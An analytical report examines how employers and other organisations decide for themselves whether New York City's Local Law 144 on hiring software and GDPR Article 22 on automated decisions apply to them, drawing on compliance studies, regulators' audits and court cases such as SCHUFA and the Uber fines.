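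Clients who went ahead with an audit did not always want to know the results. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, which began with insisting that they must have supplied the wrong data. Another had clients who collected no data on sex or ethnicity and assumed that their tools therefore could not be biased.

The study's conclusion that most companies considered their tools exempt may be true, but 16 interviews with people in and around the audit business cannot establish it. Auditors mostly meet employers that have at least thought about an audit, since an employer that decides the law does not apply has no reason to contact an auditor. Auditors also have a commercial interest in the law applying more widely.

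The evidence that some clients paid for audits and then withheld them is second-hand. *Null Compliance* attributes it to auditors in a companion study. Groves and colleagues, who call the survey of employers their companion project, do not report any such clients. They say only that a missing report does not prove that no audit was done, because an employer may have commissioned one without publishing it.

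### Why publishing an audit is risky

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so the legal risk of publishing one comes from other laws. Under US federal employment law, an employer can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. Under a convention called the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny. *Null Compliance* points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency responsible, would normally need a complaint before it saw such figures.

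A low ratio can come from very few people. In DCWP's résumé-screening example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, so the ratio of their selection rate to that of white men is 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave this group out of the ratios because it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so readers can calculate the ratio themselves.

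Publishing an audit may also concede a point that a rejected applicant would otherwise have to prove. If the bank posts an audit because it accepts that the law covers its ranking, it has more or less admitted that the ranking was the largest factor in its decisions or overruled the others. The employer that *Null Compliance* found publishing an audit under a disclaimer may have wanted to avoid making that admission.

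One practitioner whom Groves and colleagues interviewed thought that published audits could serve as the basis for civil suits or action by regulators. Another thought that an injured job-seeker would face an impossible burden of proof in a complaint to DCWP. The law preserves applicants' existing right to sue, and DCWP passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. An employer's lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing an audit even if a suit were unlikely.

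### The case for a narrow rule

"Substantially assist" is hard to apply without a definition. One lawyer might apply it to a ranking that counts for a fifth of the decision, and another only to one that counts for at least half. Under DCWP's rule, an employer with a written scoring procedure can usually check in a few minutes whether the law covers its tool. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* presents the final rules as an attempt to clarify which tools the law covers, and the clarification helps employers that want to comply.

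A wider rule could also waste money on tools that hardly matter. A ranking worth 5 per cent of the decision will seldom change who gets an interview, but auditing it could cost as much as auditing one that determines the outcome alone. The results could also mislead, because when a tool scores applicants, the audit measures how the scores differ between groups regardless of how much they count. A badly skewed score with a weight of 5 per cent would produce alarming results despite barely affecting who is hired.

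These are good arguments for having a clear test and exempting minor tools, but not for drawing the line where the rule does. The rule covers the charity's ranking, which has a weight of 24 per cent, and exempts the insurer's, which has a weight of 45. A minimum weight of 10 per cent would be just as clear, and would exempt minor tools while still covering the insurer's. It would not help applicants find out whether the law applied, though, because they cannot see how much weight an employer gives a tool.

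## What do missing audit reports in New York show?

Outsiders cannot see how heavily an employer relies on its hiring software, but they can look for the audit summary that covered employers must post. In autumn 2023, a few months after New York City began to enforce Local Law 144, 155 Cornell University students searched for these summaries for the study *Null Compliance*. They checked 391 employers, and the study counted reports from 18. These numbers do not show whether most employers were ignoring the law.

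### How the students searched

The students earned extra credit in a lecture course for the work. After an hour of training, they searched as a motivated applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They looked for the audit report and the notice that tells applicants about the tool. To avoid harming their own prospects, they did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

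In the first round, each student searched one employer, and each of those employers had two searchers. In the second round, each student searched three more employers, with less overlap. The students therefore made at most 620 searches for 391 employers, so at least 162 employers had only one searcher. The researchers asked students to save anything that might be relevant and then removed the mistakes. Only 31 per cent of the documents that students thought might be audit reports were audit reports. Employers' websites also carry privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits, and even trained searchers had trouble telling these apart from the audit reports.

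| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Applicant notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| With no open jobs in New York | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers posted both an audit report and a notice in a form that met the researchers' reading of the law. Another seven posted a report without an adequate notice, and two posted a notice without a report. The seven may have sent their notices by email, which the law allows. The two are harder to excuse, because they told applicants that they use a covered tool, which requires a public audit summary.

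Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that took part in the study, then emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything. It sent 387 emails in the second round, and 26 employers completed its survey. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them, and three said it did in some way. Two of the three supplied an audit report that the search had missed. One employer said it avoided such tools for New York jobs.

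The 23 replies are the most direct evidence of employers assessing themselves, but they are hard to interpret. A firm that reads every résumé by hand would be right to say the law does not apply to it, but a firm that had wrongly decided its ranking software had too little influence on hiring to be covered would say the same. Most employers didn't reply, so nobody can tell what they would have said, and those with unpublished audits had good reason to ignore the email.

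### Which employers were in the sample

The list began with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers added the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers and the employers from a pilot study, removed firms based far from New York or with no presence in the United States, and drew 391 at random from the remaining 511. The sample is therefore most informative about professional jobs. *Null Compliance* warns that employers elsewhere in the job market may use these tools more or less often and may differ in how much they disclose. For example, a warehouse operator that hires thousands of hourly workers a year has more reason to automate its screening than a consultancy that hires twenty analysts.

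Adding the pilot employers probably raised the count of reports. The pilot, a search for audit reports in the law's first month, found 14 from employers. If all 14 were among the 511 firms, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them. More than half of the 18 reports could then have come from employers listed because they were already known to have published one. Some of the 14 may have belonged on the list anyway because they hired Cornell graduates, but the share of ordinary graduate employers with a report could easily be below 5 per cent.

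Missed reports have the opposite effect. Of the 26 employers that replied to the email, two had a report that the students had overlooked. If the same share of the employers that did not reply had one, the search missed roughly 30 reports in all. The true number is probably lower, because an employer that has published an audit can easily answer the email and is more likely to reply. Still, some of the missing reports were hard to find. Students who failed to find a report had clicked through 19 pages on average.

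The search also took place early, when employers had known the final rule for about six months and auditing hiring software was a new business. Some employers may still have been waiting for an auditor, but that could not explain many missing reports in a similar search in 2026.

### Seven reasons for a missing report

*Null Compliance* lists seven situations that could leave a searcher with nothing. They differ in what they would mean legally.

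| Situation | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no AEDT | No |
| It uses an AEDT and has not heard of the law | Yes |
| It uses hiring software that it has judged to be out of scope | Only if its judgement is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking or waiting for an auditor | Yes, if it uses the tool in the meantime |
| It has an audit and withholds the results to reduce its legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
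| It has an audit and sends applicants their notices by email or post | Not by sending notices this way |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the audit summary has to be conspicuous |

Sending notices by email or post explains a missing notice but not a missing audit report, because employers must publish the audit summary on their website however they contact applicants. Of the six remaining explanations for a missing report, only an employer's judgment that its own software is out of scope directly involves self-assessed applicability. Attributing all 373 missing reports to self-assessment would mean counting firms that have no software, have never heard of the law or know they are breaking it.

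The students found some employers that seemed to have misread the scope test. Several had posted statements that looked like applicant notices but said that the company did not use AEDTs or did not rely on them alone. Not relying on a tool alone does not take it out of scope, as the bank's 40 per cent ranking shows. Employers that gave this reason may still have been outside the law's scope, but the reason was not enough to establish that.

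### What the numbers allow

Because of null compliance, nobody can simply count the missing reports as violations, but the Cornell figures do set some limits. Take the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, and let u be the share of them that used a tool within the law's scope. If every employer that posted a report was one of them, the share of covered employers that posted one is

14 ÷ (267 × u)

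| Share of the 267 with a covered tool (u) | Covered employers | Share of them with a posted report |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 14 | 100% |
| 10% | about 27 | 52% |
| 20% | about 53 | 26% |
| 50% | about 134 | 10% |
| 100% | 267 | 5% |

The 14 reports are consistent with very different rates of compliance, depending on how many employers had a covered tool. If one in ten did, about half of the covered employers published their audits, which would be respectable for a new law with hardly any enforcement. If one in two did, nine out of ten covered employers published nothing.

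The formula assumes that only employers covered by the law posted audit reports, but the audit posted beneath a disclaimer casts doubt on that. If the law did not cover four of the 14 employers, the share at u = 10 per cent falls from 52 per cent to 37 per cent. The formula also assumes that the students found every report. If all 14 employers were covered but the students missed reports from six other covered employers, the same share rises to 75 per cent.

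If both assumptions hold, the result is a minimum for the coverage rate, because that rate also includes employers that are waiting for an auditor or hiding an audit. At u = 10 per cent, the coverage rate could be anywhere from 52 to 100 per cent.

The follow-up survey does not give a reliable estimate of u. Three of the 26 employers that replied (12 per cent) said that the law applied to them, and using that figure for u would put the publication rate at about 45 per cent. This calculation is circular because it counts only the employers that accept that they are covered, when the question is how many others are covered and do not accept it. Surveys of AI in recruitment do not help much either, because they include software that schedules interviews or summarises résumés, much of which is outside the law.

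*Null Compliance* says that researchers can measure a compliance rate but not a non-compliance rate. This slightly overstates what they can measure, because calculating a compliance rate also requires knowing the number of covered employers, as the paper later acknowledges.

### Why almost every published result looks good

The 18 employers posted only 13 different reports, because some used the same vendor and posted the same document. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports, 377 (98 per cent) are at or above the four-fifths line of 0.8, and nine are below it.

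The tools may in fact treat groups that equally, since vendors know the 0.8 convention and have good reason to design for it. But selective publication would produce the same pattern. Suppose 40 employers commission audits, and half of them learn that at least one group's ratio is below 0.8. If 12 of the 20 employers with good results publish, but only one of the 20 with bad results does, the public sees 13 reports, and 12 of them show no ratio below 0.8. A reader would conclude that bias is rare, even though half of the audits found a problem.

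Two pieces of evidence point towards selection. *Null Compliance* cites interviews with people in the audit business who said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the 0.8 line. Auditors gain from a reputation for finding problems, so their impressions should be discounted somewhat, but the gap between "many, perhaps most" and nine ratios out of 386 is large. The second piece of evidence is a single employer that posted an audit in which two groups had ratios below 0.8, then took it down before the students began, though others had archived a copy. The employer did not answer the researchers, and it may have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

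The rules on what a report must include also make the results look better. The reports omitted 20 per cent of impact ratios under the exception for groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Most of these ratios were for indigenous groups. Ratios for such small groups vary more, so they are more likely than others to fall below 0.8. One report, on the property company Lendlease, gave no ratios by race.

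The 386 ratios are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 13 documents. A few employers that withheld bad results, or a few vendors with well-designed products, could account for the whole pattern.

Selective publication affects the coverage rate in two ways. An employer that hides a bad audit result still counts as treating itself as covered, while one that responds to a bad result by concluding that its tool was never an AEDT has opted out of scope. Neither publishes its audit, so a searcher would find no report on either employer's website, just as for a firm with no software.

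### What the state's auditors did

The New York State Comptroller audits public bodies in the state and, unlike the students, could question the officials in charge. The Comptroller's audit, 2024-N-6, appeared in December 2025 and covers July 2023 to June 2025, the first two years of enforcement. It examined DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, rather than employers. The fullest account of its contents is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for DCI, a consultancy that sells audits of hiring software.

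The auditors interviewed staff at DCWP, the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, and the city's Commission on Human Rights. They read DCWP's procedures, tested its complaint system, and repeated its review of 32 companies. They also searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for vendors and employers that the law might cover.

The complaint system mattered most because DCWP relied on complaints to decide where to look. The auditors phoned 311, the city's general helpline, posing as people with a complaint about hiring software. According to DLA Piper, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt add that the helpline often sent callers to other agencies and told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law. DCWP's website gave no specific instructions for complaints about AEDTs, and the department had not looked into why it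 received so few complaints.

In June 2025, DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and had not had "a significant number" of complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency would continue with "an education-first approach".

The small number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who receive no notice can seldom recognise a violation and report it, and those who did suspect something had roughly a one-in-four chance of reaching the right agency by phone. Misrouted calls cannot fully explain the small number, however. If three in four phone complaints were misrouted, the true number was about four times what DCWP received by phone, which is still small.

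### One problem or seventeen

DCWP had reviewed 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations. Lawyers and consultants have since quoted this comparison widely, but it is easy to misread.

All 32 companies had published bias audits. DCWP took their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with audits online. The 17 potential violations, as Timko and Schmidt describe them, concern the quality of those audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. None involves an employer that had decided the law did not apply to it.

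For the same reason, the finding does not mean that 17 out of 32 employers break the law, let alone that half of New York's employers do. One company could account for several of the 17 potential violations. They are only potential because nobody has ruled on any of them, and they can be violations only if the law covers the company. If one of the 32 had published an audit that the law did not require, flaws in that audit would not be violations.

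The comparison does show that DCWP's checks were weak. Checking a public document against a list of legal requirements is one of the easiest kinds of inspection, yet the department missed nearly everything the auditors flagged. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" and did not use it. If all 17 cases were real violations and DCWP would notice one in 17, an employer with a flawed audit and a one-in-ten chance of review would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting caught. Even at the theoretical maximum penalty of $547,500 a year, the expected fine would be about $3,200.

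Reading documents more carefully would not expose an employer that wrongly decided the law did not apply to it and published nothing. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes that the department could ask the Office of Technology and Innovation to help decide whether a tool was an AEDT, but did not consistently do so. Engineers could have answered part of that question, such as whether a program sets its own weights by machine learning, but not how much recruiters relied on the ranking.

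The Comptroller's auditors also concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it. *Null Compliance* takes the common view that the department has no power to investigate on its own initiative, which would make a complaint the only way to start an investigation. The auditors' view is more convincing, since DCWP reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints and cited a shortage of resources when it defended its reliance on them. DCWP lacks an easy way to tell which employers with missing audit reports are worth investigating.

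### What the city agreed to and what it refused

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, training for the staff who handle them, and a record of each complaint from arrival to outcome. It also promised to consult the Office of Technology and Innovation, to check whether employers renew their audits every year, and to use interviews, demonstrations of the software and system documents in its investigations.

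According to Timko and Schmidt, DCWP would not study why complaints are so rare, set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about, or fully investigate the potential violations the auditors identified, though it might look at some of them.

DCWP's refusals matter more for self-assessed applicability than the changes it accepted. Better complaint handling helps applicants who already know that an employer used a tool, and yearly renewal checks catch employers that published once and then lapsed. Neither is likely to catch an employer that has never published anything or sent a notice. The interviews and demonstrations could expose an employer's wrong decision about scope, but only after DCWP has identified the employer, and it declined to build a process for identifying such employers.

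DCWP also told the auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That was true, but the department had looked only at 32 of the few employers that had published audit reports. Under null compliance, a missing report cannot be counted as a violation, and for the same reason it cannot be counted as a sign that the employer has nothing to report.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has since become more aggressive, though mostly in enforcing other laws. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms over minimum pay. It also describes a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties and nearly $1 million in restitution against an employment agency that had charged job-seekers illegal placement fees. The hiring law also applies to employment agencies,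 but that case was about fees. The new rules that WilmerHale lists as proposed in November 2026 concern hidden charges and customer-service chatbots.

The hiring rule appears not to have changed. In July 2026 the city's rulemaking site still showed the version DCWP adopted in 2023, with no amendment. DCWP's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, looked much the same in August 2026 as it had three years earlier. It said DCWP "will begin enforcement" on 5 July 2023, and the most recent events it listed were three educational roundtables from May 2023.

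Neither page mentions a penalty under the law, but this is weak evidence that there has been none. Neither is a register of cases, and the Comptroller's auditors described enforcement actions in the first two years as rare rather than non-existent. Much of the talk of a crackdown on hiring software is prediction. In August 2026, Washington Legal Foundation acknowledged "quiet enforcement activity" but warned employers not to mistake it for low risk.

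New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees. In May 2026 Council Member Julie Won proposed an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight within DCWP to take complaints about automated decisions in hiring, housing and credit, as reported in Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The office would give applicants a clearer place to complain, but they would still need to know that a tool had ranked them. DCWP's commissioner, Samuel Levine, has emphasized enforcing existing city laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

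If DCWP does turn to enforcing the hiring law, someone could use the Cornell researchers' public archive to search the same 391 employers again. If the rule had not changed, a jump in reports would suggest that some employers that had published none were covered all along. It would not prove this, because more employers may use such software now than in 2023, and a few fines could frighten others into publishing audits the law does not require of them.

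## When does a human reviewer take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone. An organisation can therefore try to avoid it by having a person review the result, whereas an employer in New York can avoid the hiring law by giving its software less weight. Whether the review takes a decision outside Article 22 depends on what the reviewer does.

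### The three conditions

Article 22 applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives cancelling a contract and refusing a social benefit as examples of legal effects. The GDPR's examples of similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. Choosing which advertisement to show someone usually does not have such an effect.

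An organisation first judges for itself whether Article 22's three conditions are met, and it needs no approval and does not have to report its conclusion to the authorities. It can argue that its software only makes recommendations, that a person takes the decision, or that the effect is minor. Human involvement is the easiest of these to arrange. For example, a lender can have a clerk review the score before the letter is sent, but it cannot make the effect of refusing a loan minor. Davis and Schwemer (2023) note in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* that several legal scholars think a human with some discretion over the final decision is enough to avoid the article.

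A decision that meets all three conditions can still be lawful. The organisation may automate it if that is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

These exceptions affect whether a firm benefits from adding a reviewer. Suppose a lender refuses 4,000 applications a year, and one refused applicant in twenty contests the result. If the lender accepts that Article 22 applies and can use an exception, its staff would have to review 200 cases, which takes 50 hours at 15 minutes each. To take every refusal outside the article through real review, they would have to review all 4,000, which takes 1,000 hours. Adding a reviewer makes more sense if no exception fits, if the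 lender doesn't want to explain its model, or if each review takes ten seconds instead of 15 minutes.

Scholars used to disagree about whether Article 22 bans the decisions it covers or only lets people object to them. According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), the Court of Justice of the EU settled this in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which treats the article as a prohibition in principle. An organisation therefore has to work out whether the article covers a decision before automating it, and cannot wait for someone to object.

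### What makes a reviewer count

The Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), issued the main guidelines in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide by the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes their warning that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". A person who routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If the software makes a recommendation and a person weighs other factors before deciding, the decision falls outside Article 22.

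The Spanish guide turns this into a list of things to check:

- **Authority.** The reviewer's job must include the power to alter the outcome. A prison officer who passes on a prediction of reoffending, and then carries out the judge's decision on parole, has no such power.
- **Competence.** The reviewer must understand the subject and the system's limits. Only a specialist in the relevant field can properly dispute an automated diagnosis.
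- **Independence and diligence.** The employer must not penalise disagreement or cap the number of decisions a reviewer may dispute. Reviewers may also defer to the machine out of habit, so somebody has to keep checking them.
- **Means.** The reviewer needs the information behind the decision, tools to analyse it, a chance to step in before the decision takes effect, and enough time.

The guide illustrates the last point with a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, or about 21 pages a minute. According to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025 also requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority.

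None of this guidance specifies how often a reviewer must disagree with the software. A clerk who accepts 98 of the software's 100 refusals may be carefully checking a good model or barely looking at the screen. To tell the difference, an authority would need to know how long the clerk spent on each file, what information she had, and what happened to colleagues who overruled the software.

Under the 2018 guidelines, organisations should use their data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, to record the degree of human involvement in their decisions. This record gives an inspector more information than New York's law does, but the organisation writes the assessment itself and does not have to publish it.

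### Uber's reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, who wanted to know how software had affected their work. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic.

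The ruling makes it harder for a firm to avoid Article 22 by using a human reviewer, because Uber had to produce the evidence. The drivers could not have proved what happened inside Uber's fraud team. A firm that relies on a reviewer therefore needs records of what the reviewer did, at least if a case reaches court.

In the Ola case, the court also looked at steps that came before any dismissal, and treated the fraud scores and earnings profiles that Ola used when allocating rides as part of automated decision-making. That weakens the argument that a score is only one input to a decision. Mike, whose article covers these and other cases from across Europe, considers the effect too small for Article 22 if software merely fails to select someone for a single transaction, but significant if it flags or downranks a driver in a way that determines what work the driver gets later.

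A much larger case followed in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the investigation to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The French authority, CNIL, worked on the case, and its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention".

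Uber disputes this and has appealed. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that staff reviewed each case before such a suspension became permanent, and that it had never automated permanent removals (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The authority found no human reviewer, so the case gives little guidance on how good a reviewer has to be. It does make it harder to argue that an effect is too minor for Article 22, because the authority counted temporary suspensions as significant. A suspended driver cannot earn anything through the app, even if the suspension lasts only a few days.

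The fine also gives large firms a financial reason to make human review genuine. A 1 per cent chance of paying €825 million costs €8.25 million on average, which would fund a lot of review. But the fine came six years after the drivers complained in 2020. The drivers also knew that Uber had blocked them, whereas someone refused by a lender may not know that software was involved.

### When the score is itself the decision

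SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the result to banks and other firms. After being refused a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It gave her only a general account, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The regional data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether Article 22 applied.

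The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap. Article 22 would not apply to the agency, because the agency had not refused the loan, and the lender could not explain the score, because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

A savings bank might refuse an applicant a €10,000 loan after an agency's software gives her a low score and a clerk at the bank opens her file. Whether Article 22 covers the agency or the bank depends on what the clerk does.

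| What the clerk does | Bank covered? | Agency covered before SCHUFA? | Agency covered after SCHUFA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no clerk, and the bank's software refuses low scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Confirms the refusal without reading the file | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reads the file, but almost always refuses if the score is low | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Weighs the score against other evidence and often lends despite it | No | No | No |

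The agency's pre-SCHUFA column follows the usual reading at the time, that an agency only prepared a decision someone else made. The judgment matters most in the third row, where a conscientious clerk who trusted the score could previously take the whole process outside Article 22. Now the applicant has a claim against the agency even if the bank's review is genuine.

Davis and Schwemer had argued a few months earlier for a similar reading, in which a recommendation can count as a decision. They also set out the main objection, which is that counting every recommendation would make the word "solely" in Article 22 meaningless, when courts are supposed to give each word of a law some meaning. The Court's condition partly answers this objection, because a score that the clerk gives little weight remains outside the article.

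### What "draws strongly" leaves undecided

The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on the score to meet its test. The wording also varies between languages. In the English version of the Spanish authority's guide, the lender bases its decision on the score "in a decisive way", which sounds stricter than "draws strongly". In the German text, which is the authentic one because the case was heard in German, the test is whether the contract depends on the score *maßgeblich*, which can mean either "significantly" or "decisively".

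Suppose the savings bank receives 1,000 applications. It refuses 190 of the 200 applicants with low scores, and 160 of the other 800 for different reasons, such as a low income. The bank therefore refuses 95 per cent of people with low scores, which makes the score look decisive, although low scores account for only 54 per cent of all refusals (190 of 350). The judgment fits the first measure, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judgment gives little guidance on a bank that refuses 70 per cent of its low scorers.

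Under the judgment, the agency also cannot determine alone whether its score is a decision. An agency may sell the same score to a hundred lenders, some of which follow it closely and some of which hardly use it. The score is then a decision at one bank but not at another, much like the résumé ranking in New York. To judge its own position, the agency has to know how much each lender relies on the score, and lenders may have reasons to understate this.

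Austria's public employment service developed software called AMAS that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups that would get different kinds of support. The service argued that its advisers made the final decision, and a lower court agreed. On 21 December 2023, two weeks after SCHUFA, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court overturned that judgment and sent the case back. It held that the software's estimate could itself be the decision if it largely determined what the advisers did, even though they had the formal power to decide.

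In that case the software and the advisers belonged to the same organisation. If other courts follow this approach, a bank that calculates its own scores could not rely on the third row of the table either, because its score might count as a decision even though its clerk reads the file.

### Decisions made in stages

Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examined this problem, which they call "locating decisions", before SCHUFA in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). Many organisations process cases in several steps, some automated and some not, so whether a person was involved can differ between steps and between applicants. Davis and Schwemer quote their conclusion that case law and guidance offered "no easy answers".

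Selective automation is one complication. Suppose a savings bank's software refuses the 100 worst-scoring applicants out of 1,000 and sends the other 900 to a clerk, who reviews them carefully. The bank can truthfully say that people review 90 per cent of its applications, but nobody reviewed the 100 that the software refused. The overall review rate is therefore of little use in deciding whether Article 22 covers a particular person.

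An early automated step can also limit what a later reviewer can do. The retailer whose recruiters see only the 200 applicants its program ranks highest would have this problem in Paris as well. On the most natural reading, the program alone has rejected the other 1,800, so Article 22 applies to those rejections unless someone looks at the applicants' files.

How Article 22 applies is less clear when a step is significant only for some people. If a bank's software approves loan applicants with high scores and sends everyone else to a clerk, only the approvals are solely automated. Binns and Veale ask whether the law should look at the effect the step could have had or the effect it did have. If the possible effect counts, the bank needs an exception for every applicant, including those who got the loan they wanted. If the actual effect counts, the bank cannot tell whether it needs one until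 the software has produced a result.

Under SCHUFA, an early step can count as the decision, which resolves part of this problem. It remains unclear how to treat a sequence of small steps that matter only in combination. Mike proposes that courts add up the effects of such steps on a person's livelihood, credit or benefits. This would make it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting up a decision, but it would also complicate the organisation's first assessment, because there may be no single team that knows the steps' combined effect.

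### What still applies outside Article 22

An organisation whose decisions fall outside Article 22 must still follow the rest of the GDPR if it processes personal data. It needs a legal basis, must treat people fairly and must tell them what it does with their data.

*Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, a May 2022 report from the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington-based think tank, reviewed more than 70 cases from 18 European countries, the UK and the EU's own data protection supervisor. Nineteen were court rulings, and the rest were decisions, opinions and guidance from data protection authorities. The review found that authorities had protected people effectively under other parts of the GDPR even when a system did not meet Article 22's conditions. They had required detailed information about how a system reached its results, used the fairness principle against discrimination,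 and set strict conditions for consent.

In a Hungarian case from early 2022, Budapest Bank used software to analyse recordings of customer calls for signs of dissatisfaction, and its staff used the results to choose whom to call back. Although employees made that choice and a returned call is hardly a legal effect, the Hungarian authority fined the bank 250 million forints for failings that included lacking a valid legal basis and not telling customers about the analysis.

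The review also found that authorities were testing claims of human involvement more thoroughly, by looking at an organisation's structure, reporting lines and staff training. But the 70 cases include only those that reached a court or an authority, or that an authority chose to write about, so they cannot show how many organisations have wrongly concluded that their reviewers are good enough.

One of the remaining protections, the GDPR's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions, may itself depend on Article 22. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Rijo notes that an organisation claiming a trade secret must put the claim to an authority or a court and cannot simply refuse to answer. But Mike reports that national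 courts disagree about whether the right exists only when Article 22 applies. Where courts limit it in this way, a lender that considers its clerk's review meaningful can reply that there was no automated decision to explain, which leaves the applicant without information that would help her challenge that view.

### The proposed rewording in the EU

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. (A separate part of the package, on the AI Act, has already become law.) The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a rule that organisations may make them only in the three listed situations. It would also clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

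AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on solely automated decisions. The change of wording probably matters less than this objection suggests, because a rule that allows such decisions in only three situations still forbids them in all others. The clarification about contracts would have a greater effect. A lender that could rely on the contract exception would have less need to pretend that a clerk had made the decision, but applicants would lose an argument against full automation.

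The member states have changed their position on the proposal in the Council of the EU, which has to agree the law with the European Parliament. Their first draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. By May 2026 a later draft had restored much of the rewrite but kept the "right not to be subject" wording. It moved the point about contracts to a recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding in the way an article is. Barczentewicz, who had supported the Commission's clarification, complains in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the draft also leaves the EDPB to specify the criteria for Article 22 decisions. However, the GDPR already gives the EDPB a similar task, so this is a smaller change than it sounds.

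The Council agreed its negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin once Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Rijo reported on 25 October that Parliament did not yet have one (*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The original Article 22 therefore remains in force. The Commission's proposal kept the word "solely", so an organisation would still have to judge whether its reviewers' involvement was meaningful.

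### The UK's replacement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means without needing one of the three exceptions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

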